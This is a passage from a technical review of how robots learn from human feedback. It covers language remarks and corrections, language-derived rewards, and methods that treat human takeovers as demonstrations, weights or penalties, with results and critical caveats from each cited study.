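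The headline figure of 23.9% comes from a survey at the end. People rated each method from 1 to 5 on how quickly the robot adapted, whether they noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their experience and trust. An increase of 23.9% would raise an average rating from 3.0 to 3.7. The figure measures people's opinion of the teaching process, not how well the robot handled the spoon.

Remarks also took 11.3% less time per answer than comparisons, including the time to type them. Nine of the ten people considered remarks time-efficient, while only one considered comparisons time-efficient. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than remarks (six). Choosing A or B takes less effort than composing a sentence, even if watching both trajectories takes longer.

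Bıyık writes in his overview that learning from language is "almost 2× faster in wall-clock time" than learning from comparisons, because people watch one trajectory instead of two. The study's 11.3% reduction in time per answer does not support that figure for individual answers, since it makes each one only about 1.13 times as fast. The total teaching time could still halve if the robot also needed about 44% fewer answers, but neither paper reports the total time needed to reach a given level of performance. Showing one trajectory instead of two halves the viewing time if they are equally long, but typing uses up much of the saving.

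Ten other people compared active and random choice of trajectories, giving 20 remarks under each method. Their survey scores averaged 8.31% higher for active choice. Their ratings of the robot's best trajectory were also higher, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p < 0.33). The study was a weak test of active choice because each method had only 32 trajectories to choose from and showed 20, so the two must often have shown the same ones.

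These results do not show that novices can teach robots by talking to them. Participants in both groups rated their machine-learning experience at 4.1 out of 5 on average, and 17 of the 20 had interacted with a robot before. The instructions gave examples of suitable remarks, such as "move faster", and asked participants to have the robot avoid the pan, which left speed as the main thing they could decide for themselves.

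### Words and features the robot doesn't know

Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that their system handles only objects included in its training. Each remark also concerns a single feature, so a user would have to split "slower, and farther from the pan" into two remarks.

A request about a feature the trajectory network doesn't represent may do more harm than a request the robot ignores. Suppose the owner says "be quieter", but the network has never received any information about sound. T5 will still convert her words into a direction with a length of about 1, perhaps close to "slower". The robot will then update its reward as it would for any other remark, because the method includes no way to flag remarks that have no match in the latent space.

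A person can also teach the robot the missing feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which the person guides the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, she starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away. A network learns a value that falls steadily along each path, which the robot can then include in its reward. This takes more effort than making a remark, and the person first has to realise that the feature is missing.

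Vague remarks are a different problem, because the robot may know every relevant feature and still not know which one the speaker means. Hirota and colleagues' example is "Be careful around that stove", which could be a request to slow down or to keep away. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a demonstration to fill in what an instruction leaves out, such as the object in "Stay close" or the relation in "Table". It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. But a program generated the vague instructions, and each referred to a single active feature, so this was an easier test than ordinary conversation.

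A physical correction can also clarify a remark. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads what a person says as she corrects the robot's motion. It marks the features she seems to mean, estimates how their weights should change, and gives its confidence in each estimate. If she steers a car away from a cone and a puddle while saying "Stay away from the cones!", the system changes the weight for cones and leaves the one for puddles almost as it was. If she says only "Stay away!", the language model marks both with less confidence, and the system relies more on her steering. In simulated driving and manipulation, the method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining them with language by simple rules. It needs no dataset of paired trajectories and remarks, but designers have to list the features,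 whereas Yang and colleagues' trajectory network learns them from images and sensor readings.

### Letting people name the criteria

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) combines language with comparisons. A person watches two complete trajectories, names criteria such as speed or carefulness, and picks the better trajectory on each. In *MAPL*, the walking-robot system described earlier, the researchers chose three criteria in advance. The freeform method trains one reward model that takes the criterion as text, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same.

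The policy receives a separate score for each criterion instead of a single total, and a user can later ask for different scores without retraining it. On four tasks with a real arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, and two in simulation, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods that learned from success labels or overall comparisons. However, it requires people to watch two trajectories, which comparative remarks avoid.

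People can comment even more freely if a large language model interprets what they write. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues asked 26 people to criticise a program's path across a grid, and a language model converted each comment into labels for individual squares. The program strayed less from the target path after four comments than after four comparisons, provided that people had been told how to phrase their feedback. Without instructions, someone might write "Follow the gray path", which the language model could not see. The participants knew the correct path from the start, so the study, like the coffee-mug study by Merker and colleagues, tested how well they could describe a goal.

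Language may be most useful where answering many questions is a burden. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, found free language less demanding than exhaustive comparisons. A fixed questionnaire was also easy to answer, but researchers would have to write a new one for every new robot ability. The paper does not claim that the robots behaved better as a result. People can also combine remarks with trajectory rankings. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a language model to infer preferences from both, and choose further questions to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

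## Language corrections that change what a policy does

The robot uses a person's comparative remarks to infer what she values, but a sentence can also change its behaviour more directly. If the robot is about to put the mug down beside the table, its owner can say "move to the left", and the robot can obey at once if it understands the command. But unless the software stores the sentence or retrains a model on it, she will have to repeat it next time.

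### Overriding the next command

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built a robot that obeys spoken corrections immediately and learns from them. Its policy has two levels. Every four seconds, the high-level policy uses recent camera images to choose a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy turns that command into movements of two arms. If a person says "stop" and then gives a correction, the correction temporarily replaces the high-level policy's command.

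The software saves her words with the camera images, starting two seconds before she spoke to allow for her reaction time. It later retrains the high-level policy on these corrections and the original data, leaving the low-level policy unchanged. The method resembles DAgger, except that the person supplies the right sentence instead of the right motor command, so she never has to take the controls.

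The researchers ran 20 trials per condition on three tasks: packing a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small bag, scooping three ingredients into a bag to make trail mix, and wiping sticky sweets off a plate. They measured success at successive stages of each task.

| Task | Success by stage before corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
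| Making trail mix | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 85%, 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

The paper's introduction describes these results as improvements "from 15% to 50%" with live corrections and "from 15% to 45%" after retraining. The numbers match the smallest and largest gains at any stage. They look like success rates before and after, but no stage started at 15%.

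Retraining needed few corrections. For the bag task, people gave 2,028 corrections, about 5% of the number of labelled segments in the original data. The high-level policy had rarely issued corrections before retraining, but afterwards it did so without help, for example by choosing "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag.

The operators who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, but operators like these had also recorded the training demonstrations by teleoperation, 1,170 of them for the bag task, so they were not new to the robot. Shi and colleagues do not report how many operators took part. During earlier test runs, whenever an operator wished she could ask for a particular adjustment, the team recorded demonstrations of it. A newcomer might well ask for something the low-level policy had not been trained to do.

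The low-level policy also limits how much good advice can help. Even when a person chose the commands, the robot often failed, and it did only slightly better than it did after retraining. Newer robot models may raise that limit. The model in *π0.7* (2026) learned from prompts that describe how to do a task as well as what to do, and it can follow varied instructions in unfamiliar places.

### Editing the list of features

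Some corrections concern a feature that the robot's reward leaves out. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model, GPT-4o, to edit the list of features after each correction. The model considers three kinds of edit, always in the same order:

- *Add*: If no existing feature accounts for the correction, the model proposes one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
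- *Generalise*: The model infers the purpose of the correction and broadens features to match. Distance from the laptop might become distance from all electronic devices.
- *Mask*: The model checks each feature and removes any that are irrelevant.

In FLEX, the sentence determines which features count, and the robot then learns their weights from demonstrations. FLEX therefore ignores the words "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop", although a system that learns from comparative remarks would use them.

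The edits, including mistaken ones, carry over to later trips. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wrongly believes that a bowl matters and says "Go near the bowl," so FLEX adds a feature for it. She then asks the robot not to spill coffee on her laptop, and FLEX adds a second feature. When the bowl is later in the same place as the laptop, the two features pull the arm in opposite directions until she tells the robot to ignore the bowl.

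Next, a phone appears beside the laptop. The robot has no feature for phones, but it avoids both objects while the laptop is there, so the user has no reason to correct it. The problem becomes visible only when someone takes the laptop away. The user then says "Don't spill on my phone too", and FLEX broadens the laptop feature to cover electronics.

In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. When GPT-4o rewrote the whole list in one step, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99.

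The researchers also tested each kind of edit separately in 105 trials. GPT-4o made the wrong decision in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

Twelve people from a university then typed corrections themselves. Five had little or no experience with robots, and the paper does not report their results separately. After a ten-minute tutorial, each person gave five corrections with each of three methods: FLEX, the method that only adds features and the one that only removes them. The tasks were carrying coffee past electronics, a candle past flammable objects and a bowling ball past fragile ones.

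Participants rated FLEX higher than the add-only method for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the remove-only method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). They did not find FLEX significantly easier to use than either method.

As in the coffee-mug study described earlier, the researchers set the goals. Participants could also watch the desired motion next to the robot's current one. Both motions were simulated because some competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' sentences with experts' demonstrations on a physical Franka arm. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, but no participant corrected a physical robot and saw it improve.

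FLEX also relies on GPT-4o's common sense to interpret the corrections. That works for widely shared wishes, such as keeping coffee off electronics, but can fail for personal or unusual ones.

### Turning a task description into a reward

Sometimes a person wants the robot to do something new, so there is no earlier attempt to correct. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turns a description of the task into a reward the robot can use for practice. It trains a neural network to estimate, from a video and an instruction, how much of the task the robot has completed. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. If the video does not match the instruction, the target is zero for every frame.

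A network trained only on successful demonstrations may give high scores to failures, because it has never seen one. Recording failures would take extra work, so Zhang and colleagues create them by playing part of a successful video backwards. If the robot has just picked up a cup, the reversed frames look as if it is dropping it. Bıyık, who worked on the method, gives an example with a six-frame video that runs to frame 4 and then goes back two frames:

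| Frame shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target progress | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

The network therefore learns to lower its progress estimate when the robot moves further from completing the task. It receives position information only for the first frame, which makes it harder to estimate progress by counting frames.

To test the rewinding, the researchers used the network to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks. The correlation with the correct order was 0.82, but it fell to 0.56 when they trained the network without rewound videos. The correlation was −0.18 for VLC, a competing method that learns to give later frames higher scores.

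The system uses these progress estimates to train an initial policy from existing demonstrations. The robot then practises the new task, and reinforcement learning improves the policy. On eight new tasks in the Meta-World simulator, typical success reached 79%, about twice that of VLC.

The physical robot had two inexpensive Koch arms. Zhang and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations of each of 20 tasks to train the policy. They trained the reward network on half of them, plus about 356,000 trajectories from public datasets. Across the five tasks they tested, average success rose from 12% to 68% after about an hour of practice, the reported fivefold improvement. With VLC, it rose from 8% to 10%.

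Two of these five tasks were familiar, and the other three changed the clutter, the position of an object or the wording. For example, one instruction was to put the "fruit-colored object" in the box.

During practice, a person also had to reset the scene between attempts and tell the software when the robot succeeded. Each attempt lasted at most 250 steps, so 50,000 steps meant at least 200 attempts. The method replaces demonstrations of the new task with about an hour of supervision, and the researchers did not test whether novices could provide it.

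After practice, the improvement stays in the policy. However, the reward measures only progress towards the described goal, not whether the robot moves the way its owner prefers. Practice with this reward also did little for policies that confidently performed the wrong task, because they took too long to unlearn it.

### Which failures one sentence can repair

Since retraining takes time and data, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, studied what a person can correct while a vision-language-action model's weights stay fixed. They ran two models on 90 simulated tasks outside their training set. One annotator then sorted the instructions on which each model had failed at least once:

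| Failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle one in the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when the instruction asks for milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches for the right object but does not go low enough | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

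The method targets only execution misalignment. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a correction such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." GPT-5 mini converts this into a direction, a size and a time window. "More", for instance, means 0.5 to 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows. During the window, the software adds a movement to the policy's actions, building it up gradually and then reducing it to zero. The policy completes the rest of the task by itself.

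This method can correct a grasp that is too high, but it cannot make the policy take a different bowl because of how it uses the language correction. A system that can edit the instruction or choose the next step could repair other kinds of failure.

In simulation, Kwon and colleagues applied corrections to π0.5. The corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks from the model's training set. On the 90 unfamiliar tasks, they recovered 33 of 328 failures, or about half of the 64 caused by execution misalignment. These figures may be too favourable because the researchers retried only failed attempts, some of which might have succeeded on a second try without a correction.

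Repeating the same correction every time can also do harm. On a task that involved putting a mug in a microwave, the researchers replayed one correction in all 50 trials. It fixed five of the nine trials that had failed without it, but caused failures in eight of the 41 that had succeeded.

The researchers applied the correction in every trial on a physical xArm7 arm. Before they moved the robot's base, the policy had picked and placed objects successfully in 95% of trials. The move made its grasps miss in similar ways each time, and a correction of fixed size suits that kind of error.

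| Task after moving the base | Successes without correction | Successes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object, first condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, familiar object, second condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for a run of ten trials. But the researchers wrote them all, so the study does not show that novices could judge the size and timing equally well. The policy learned nothing from the corrections. The software only replayed them, so a new task or another change to the setup would require a new sentence.

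Software can also reuse a correction in new situations without retraining the model. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a large language model writes the robot's program. If the program fails, a person might say "grasp the cup from the top". The model stores this as a written rule or piece of code and uses it when writing later programs.

In a study with six people, participants made an average of 4.67 corrections per trial when the system started without stored rules, and 0.83 when it kept the rules the same person had taught it on an earlier task (p = 0.036). However, the two tasks were similar, as one involved placing a cup upright on a table and the other a box upright on a shelf.

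### When a model gives the advice

Models have had mixed success at replacing the person who writes the corrections. Kwon and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini the videos of failed attempts and asked it for the same kind of correction. Its corrections recovered none of the failures, even with up to ten attempts. Chen and colleagues compared corrections from an expert with those from a vision-language model on eight physical tasks. The programs succeeded in 81% of trials with the expert's corrections and 38% with the model's. Both sets of corrections worked equally well on two simple pick-and-place tasks, but the model's led to no successes on three harder ones.

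*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the model to choose the next step instead. It tested two policies that could usually perform single skills but often stalled in longer simulated tasks. For instance, a policy might pick up a mug and then do nothing. After a stall, repeating the original instruction led to no further progress in 97% of continuations.

The coach is Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model used without further training. It uses the camera images to select the first unfinished step from a prepared list. The policy still produces every movement, and no person gave feedback in these experiments.

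Replacing the original instruction with the correct next step made stalled policies 4.6 times as likely to complete another step. The gain was 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%. These instructions came from a program that always had access to the correct step. When Qwen chose the step using only camera images, it achieved 91% of the program's gain in the states where the researchers compared the two. Paraphrasing the original instruction made no significant difference, and naming the wrong step made task success less likely.

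Keeping the coach active throughout each task lowered overall success from 47.4% to 41.9%. The coach rescued 28.7% of the attempts that the policy had failed alone, but disrupted others that would have succeeded. By these figures, the policy failed with coaching in more than 40% of the cases it had completed alone, although chance may explain some of those failures. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) addresses this risk with a model that rewrites instructions for a fixed policy and is calibrated to avoid unnecessary changes in unfamiliar situations.

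Tao and colleagues instead used the coach only to collect training data. They kept the successful attempts, replaced the coach's step-by-step instructions with the original task instruction, and retrained the policy. It could then take the next step without being prompted. They compared this with other training data on 18 long tasks in new scenes:

| Data added for retraining | Success without a coach |
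|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes | 51.9% |
| Successes with a coach that saw camera images | 56.8% |
| Successes with a coach that read a description of the simulated scene | 59.3% |

Success was only 51.7% when the coach's instructions stayed in the data. The researchers retrained only the part of the policy that predicts future video frames and left the part that produces the movements unchanged, so the gain came from better predictions of what should happen next.

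Two years earlier, Shi and colleagues had tried GPT-4V as their high-level policy, with a list of 50 useful commands. After two or three sensible choices, it often lost track of the task. It once issued the command to put a sponge in the bag while the sponge was still on the table. Qwen's results suggest that newer models can choose the next step much more reliably, although the tasks were different.

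Judging the size and timing of a movement still seems harder. Kwon and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. It generalised well to tasks that depended on meaning but misjudged lift heights, approach angles and the timing of corrections.

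## Human takeovers used as demonstrations, weights and penalties

A person who takes over a robot's controls decides how far the arm should move and when, whereas software has to work these out from a written instruction like "move down more". She probably took over because she was unhappy with what the robot was doing, so the timing is informative too. Methods that learn from such *interventions* differ in how much of this information they use and how heavily they rely on the person's own movements.

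Suppose the mug robot makes a trip of 100 steps. It carries the mug well for 45 steps and then drifts towards the laptop for 15. At step 61 its owner takes over and steers the mug clear of the laptop for 20 steps. She then hands back control, and the robot completes the last 20 steps by itself.

### Copying only the person

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trains the robot on steps 61 to 80 and discards the rest. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from the original demonstrations and all the corrections so far. "HG" stands for *human-gated*, meaning the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control.

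Ordinary DAgger needs the expert's action for every state the robot reaches. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that this means 600 actions per attempt for a 30-second task with 20 commands a second. In the version of DAgger that Kelly and colleagues tested on a car, software also randomly chose at every step whether the driver or the network was in control. Because their steering only sometimes takes effect, drivers may feel that the controls are lagging and overcorrect, and the network then learns from the overcorrections.

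The car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 recorded human actions and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain behaviour cloning. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. The researchers tested only five obstacle layouts and warn against reading much into these counts.

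HG-DAgger uses the moment when a human driver takes over to estimate risk, not to train the policy. The policy is an ensemble of networks, and the software records how much they disagree at each takeover. The average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers becomes a danger threshold. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often when the trained policy started in states above the threshold as in states below it.

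### Weighting the robot's own steps

Discarding the robot's steps has a cost, according to Mandlekar and colleagues. After retraining without them, the policy may behave quite differently and make new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. Their method, *Intervention Weighted Regression*, trains on both kinds of step. Each batch contains equal numbers of human steps (H) and robot steps (R), and the loss is the average of

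‖π(s_H) − a_H‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

People tend to take over at the hardest points of a task, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. Human steps are usually a minority of the data, so training on batches with equal numbers of human and robot steps gives those points extra weight.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, in which operators took control by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. All methods that added data received the same number of extra human steps.

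| Training | Threading a rod through a ring (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 initial demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The last two rows differ because the methods used the data differently. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their weighting to the episodes collected for HG-DAgger, the success rates were 87.3% and 85.6%.

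However, their method also copies the robot's mistakes. It would train the mug robot to repeat the 15 steps of drift. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, solve this with *Sirius*, which ignores the 15 robot steps before each takeover. That is about two seconds, the average time their operator took to react. Sirius multiplies the loss on each remaining step by

weight = desired share of training / actual share of the data

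where both shares refer to the kind of step. Human corrections get half of the training, the original demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps get what remains. If the mug trip were the only data, the three methods would use these weights:

| Method | Robot on course (1–45) | Robot drifting (46–60) | Owner in control (61–80) | Robot finishing (81–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
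| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Sirius | 0.77 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two physical ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the physical robot than the best existing methods. The physical figures come from one trained policy per method and 32 trials each. In simulation, success fell when corrections accounted for much more or much less than half of the training. It also fell when the software treated the steps before a takeover like any others.

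The trajectories with the most interventions were the most useful to keep. On one simulated task, a policy trained on only the 500 with the most interventions, out of more than 3,000, did at least as well as one trained on all of them.

One operator supervised each task, and Liu and colleagues caution that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk. The operators had to intervene less as the policies improved. The intervention rate for a later system, *ARMADA* (2025), fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more help in the first round.

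### Learning what to avoid

If the software ignores the drift, the robot won't copy it, but it won't learn that drifting is bad either. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, therefore use all 100 steps. Their method, *Expert Intervention Learning*, trains a network to give each action in each state a cost C(s, a), and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. (They write the cost as Q, but unlike the action values described earlier, lower is better.) The network incurs a penalty when it breaks one of three rules:

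- Uninterrupted steps are good enough, so their cost should be at most zero. The penalty is max(0, C(s, a)).
- Steps just before a takeover are bad, so their cost should be above zero. The penalty is max(0, −C(s, a)).
- While the person is in control, her action a should cost less than any alternative a′. The penalty is the sum of max(0, C(s, a) − C(s, a′)) over the alternatives.

If the network gives a cost of −0.4 to both step 30 and step 55, it incurs no penalty for step 30 but a penalty of 0.4 for step 55, when the mug was drifting. The third rule applies to steps 61 to 80. The designer can also label the first few of these as bad, since the owner took over in a place where the mug should never have been. (As printed, the penalties have no margin, so a network that gave every action a cost of exactly zero would also avoid them.)

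The first rule allows the robot to act differently from the person, who may prefer a slightly different route and still not intervene. HG-DAgger uses only the third rule, so according to Spencer and colleagues it teaches a car to recover from the edge of the road but not to stay away from it. In driving tests in simulation and on a real robot, their method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred steps, or about a minute, of expert control.

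The method assumes that the person takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour stops being good enough. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that this is a coarse model of people, and *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) replaces it with a probit model of when a person intervenes.

### A penalty for needing help

Expert Intervention Learning still trains the robot to copy what the person does after taking over. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) questions whether it should, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies her will learn to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

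*RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. In the mug trip, only step 60 gets the −1. The robot then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that avoids takeovers, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task.

The action value passes the penalty back to earlier steps. If the learner discounts future rewards by 5% per step, the total for this trip is −1 from step 60, about −0.49 from step 46 and about −0.05 from step 1. The total from each of the owner's own steps is 0 because she did not have to intervene again. The robot can therefore learn that her route was better than drifting towards the laptop, but not that it was better than another route that would also have satisfied her. The method relies on her taking over whenever something is wrong, including when the robot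 stalls. If she never intervened when it stood still, standing still would earn the highest reward.

Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF with simulated people of varying skill, using a scale on which a good expert scores 100. On a hopping-robot task, with a simulated person whose own policy scored only about 15, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger 25. With the best simulated person, RLIF reached 109 and HG-DAgger 80, a much smaller gap.

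These simulated people were bad at the task but could judge it well, because they decided when to intervene using a separate estimate of action values that could be much better than their own policy. In the version of HG-DAgger tested here, the person instead took over when her action differed enough from the robot's, so some of RLIF's advantage may come from better-timed takeovers. Timing mattered in a pen-turning task with the least skilled person, where RLIF scored 64 with well-timed takeovers and 28 with random ones, about the same as HG-DAgger. RLIF also did worse as the simulated person's judgement became less accurate.

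The mathematical guarantee from Luo and colleagues also depends on the person. For DAgger, the bound on how far the robot falls short of the best policy depends on how far the person's actions fall short. For RLIF, it depends on either the person's actions or the policy by which they judge the robot, whichever is better. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller worst-case bound does not guarantee a better result in every case.

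They also tested RLIF on a physical arm, where a human operator took over using a 3D mouse. After six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every test trial. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds. The operator was an expert user, so the study supports the idea that corrections need not be perfect, but it doesn't show that a novice could time them well enough.

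Liu and colleagues had less success with rewards based on interventions. They tried an existing reinforcement-learning method, which did worse than Sirius. The reward was 1 for completing the task, 0.25 for human steps and −0.25 for steps just before a takeover. The reinforcement-learning method learned only from recordings, and because the operator had rescued every attempt, it had no failed attempts to learn from. Luo and colleagues' robot kept practising, so it could find out whether its new behaviour led to another takeover.

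### Adding corrections to the robot's experience

Another option is to give the robot an ordinary task reward and use the person's corrections to help it earn that reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents one such system, *HIL-SERL*, which Luo also worked on. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *BEE* how such systems store their data. All 100 steps of the mug trip go into one collection, and the software copies the owner's 20 steps into a second collection, which also holds the demonstrations. Each training batch takes half its steps from each collection.

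The owner's steps therefore come up in training far more often than the robot's. But the robot uses them to estimate action values, so it can depart from her movements if it finds others that earn more reward. Corrections also take the robot through difficult states it would seldom get past by trial and error. HIL-SERL remains a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares a newer method with it and HG-DAgger on five physical tasks, starting each with 20 demonstrations.

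### When copying makes a large policy worse

Vision-language-action models often start out fairly competent, so poor corrections can make them worse. Zhao and colleagues started with a version of π0.5 that completed the final, precise part of plugging in a phone charger in 90% of trials. After they retrained it with DAgger on an operator's corrections, it succeeded in only 63.3%. In *ROVE* (2026), a team led by XPENG Robotics reports a similar problem with a humanoid robot. On both tasks tested, the robot performed worse after HG-DAgger than after training on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated.

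*π∗0.6* (2025) describes a way to train a large policy on mixed data without copying all of it equally. A separate network estimates the *value* of each state, meaning the total future reward to expect from there. The software uses these estimates to compute the *advantage* of a short sequence of actions:

advantage = reward collected during the sequence + value of the state afterwards − value of the state before

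A positive advantage means that the sequence went better than expected. The software converts the advantage to a binary label that marks actions as better or worse, and gives the policy this label as an extra input during training. The policy can then learn what both good and bad actions look like, and the user can ask for good ones when the robot is working. The training data for this method, called *RECAP*, include demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

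ROVE criticizes RECAP for typically treating the person's corrections as good, as HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger also do. This assumption is more reasonable for an arm with a simple gripper than for a humanoid with two dexterous hands. To take over the humanoid, an operator in a virtual-reality headset has to match the robot's whole-body pose before moving. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back, or continue for a while with a movement that was already failing.

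ROVE therefore splits the correction into an *adaptation* stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a *recovery* stage, in which the task progresses. If the mug's owner needed eight steps to adjust, adaptation would last from step 61 to step 68. Ordinary steps have a reward of −1, which favours quick completion, and the final step of a successful attempt has a reward of 0. A failed attempt and the end of the adaptation stage each incur a penalty of −500. RLIF penalises step 60, but ROVE would penalise step 68, so that the operator's fumbling also counts against the states that led to it.

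With these rewards, a state from which the robot needs 60 more steps has a value of about −60. If the robot spends 16 steps and reaches a state with a value of −40, the advantage is −16 − 40 + 60 = 4. If it drifts into a state with a value of −90 instead, the advantage is −46. ROVE labels the top 30% of sequences as good, whether they came from the person or the robot.

Averaging over clumsy and skilful recoveries would underestimate what the robot could achieve from a difficult state. ROVE's value network therefore weights errors by 0.7 when the outcome was better than its estimate and by 0.3 when it was worse. If half the attempts from a state end with a total reward of −40 and half with −100, ordinary averaging gives −70 and ROVE's weighting gives −58. For each task, the network also learns from 180 videos of people doing the task with their own hands, half of which show failed attempts.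 The network can use these videos even though they contain no robot actions, because it scores states rather than actions.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, success at erasing marks from a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. Each round added 69 to 104 episodes per task.

The evidence for moving the penalty is weaker than it first appears. The paper reports that success on the whiteboard task fell from 80% to 50% when the penalty came at the start of the takeover, but that version also estimated values over 50 steps instead of 16. When both versions used 50 steps, success was 65% with the penalty moved and 50% with it at the start, a difference of three successes in 20 test trials.

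### Following the person where she is consistent

ROVE separates the good parts of a correction from the bad by when they occur, while Zhao and colleagues' method, *BEE*, separates them by direction of movement. In an operator's corrections to a seven-joint robot arm, they found about three times as much variation in one joint as in another. For example, a person may always lower the gripper by the same amount before inserting a plug but turn the wrist differently each time.

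BEE leaves the large policy, π0.5, unchanged. A small network adjusts each action that π0.5 proposes, and a *correction model* predicts how the person would change the same proposal. For each dimension i of the action, the model gives the person's likely choice h_i and a standard deviation σ_i. The small network then looks for the action a with the highest action value, minus a penalty for moving far from the proposal, subject to

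(1/D) × sum of (a_i − h_i)² / σ_i² ≤ ε

where D is the number of dimensions. Suppose there are two, and ε is 0.3, the value used for the phone charger. The person's corrections to the gripper's height have a standard deviation of 0.2, and those to the wrist angle 0.6. If the robot departs from her likely choice by 0.4 in wrist angle alone, the left side is 0.22, which is within the limit. The same departure in height gives 2, which is far outside it. In training, the software pushes the network towards the limit without enforcing it exactly.

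Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with *RLT*, which also builds on an unchanged large policy through practice with human corrections, but does not model how consistent those corrections are. Both methods had 90 episodes for each physical task and 45 for the simulated one, including about 20 with corrections collected beforehand.

| Task | π0.5 before practice | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
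| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

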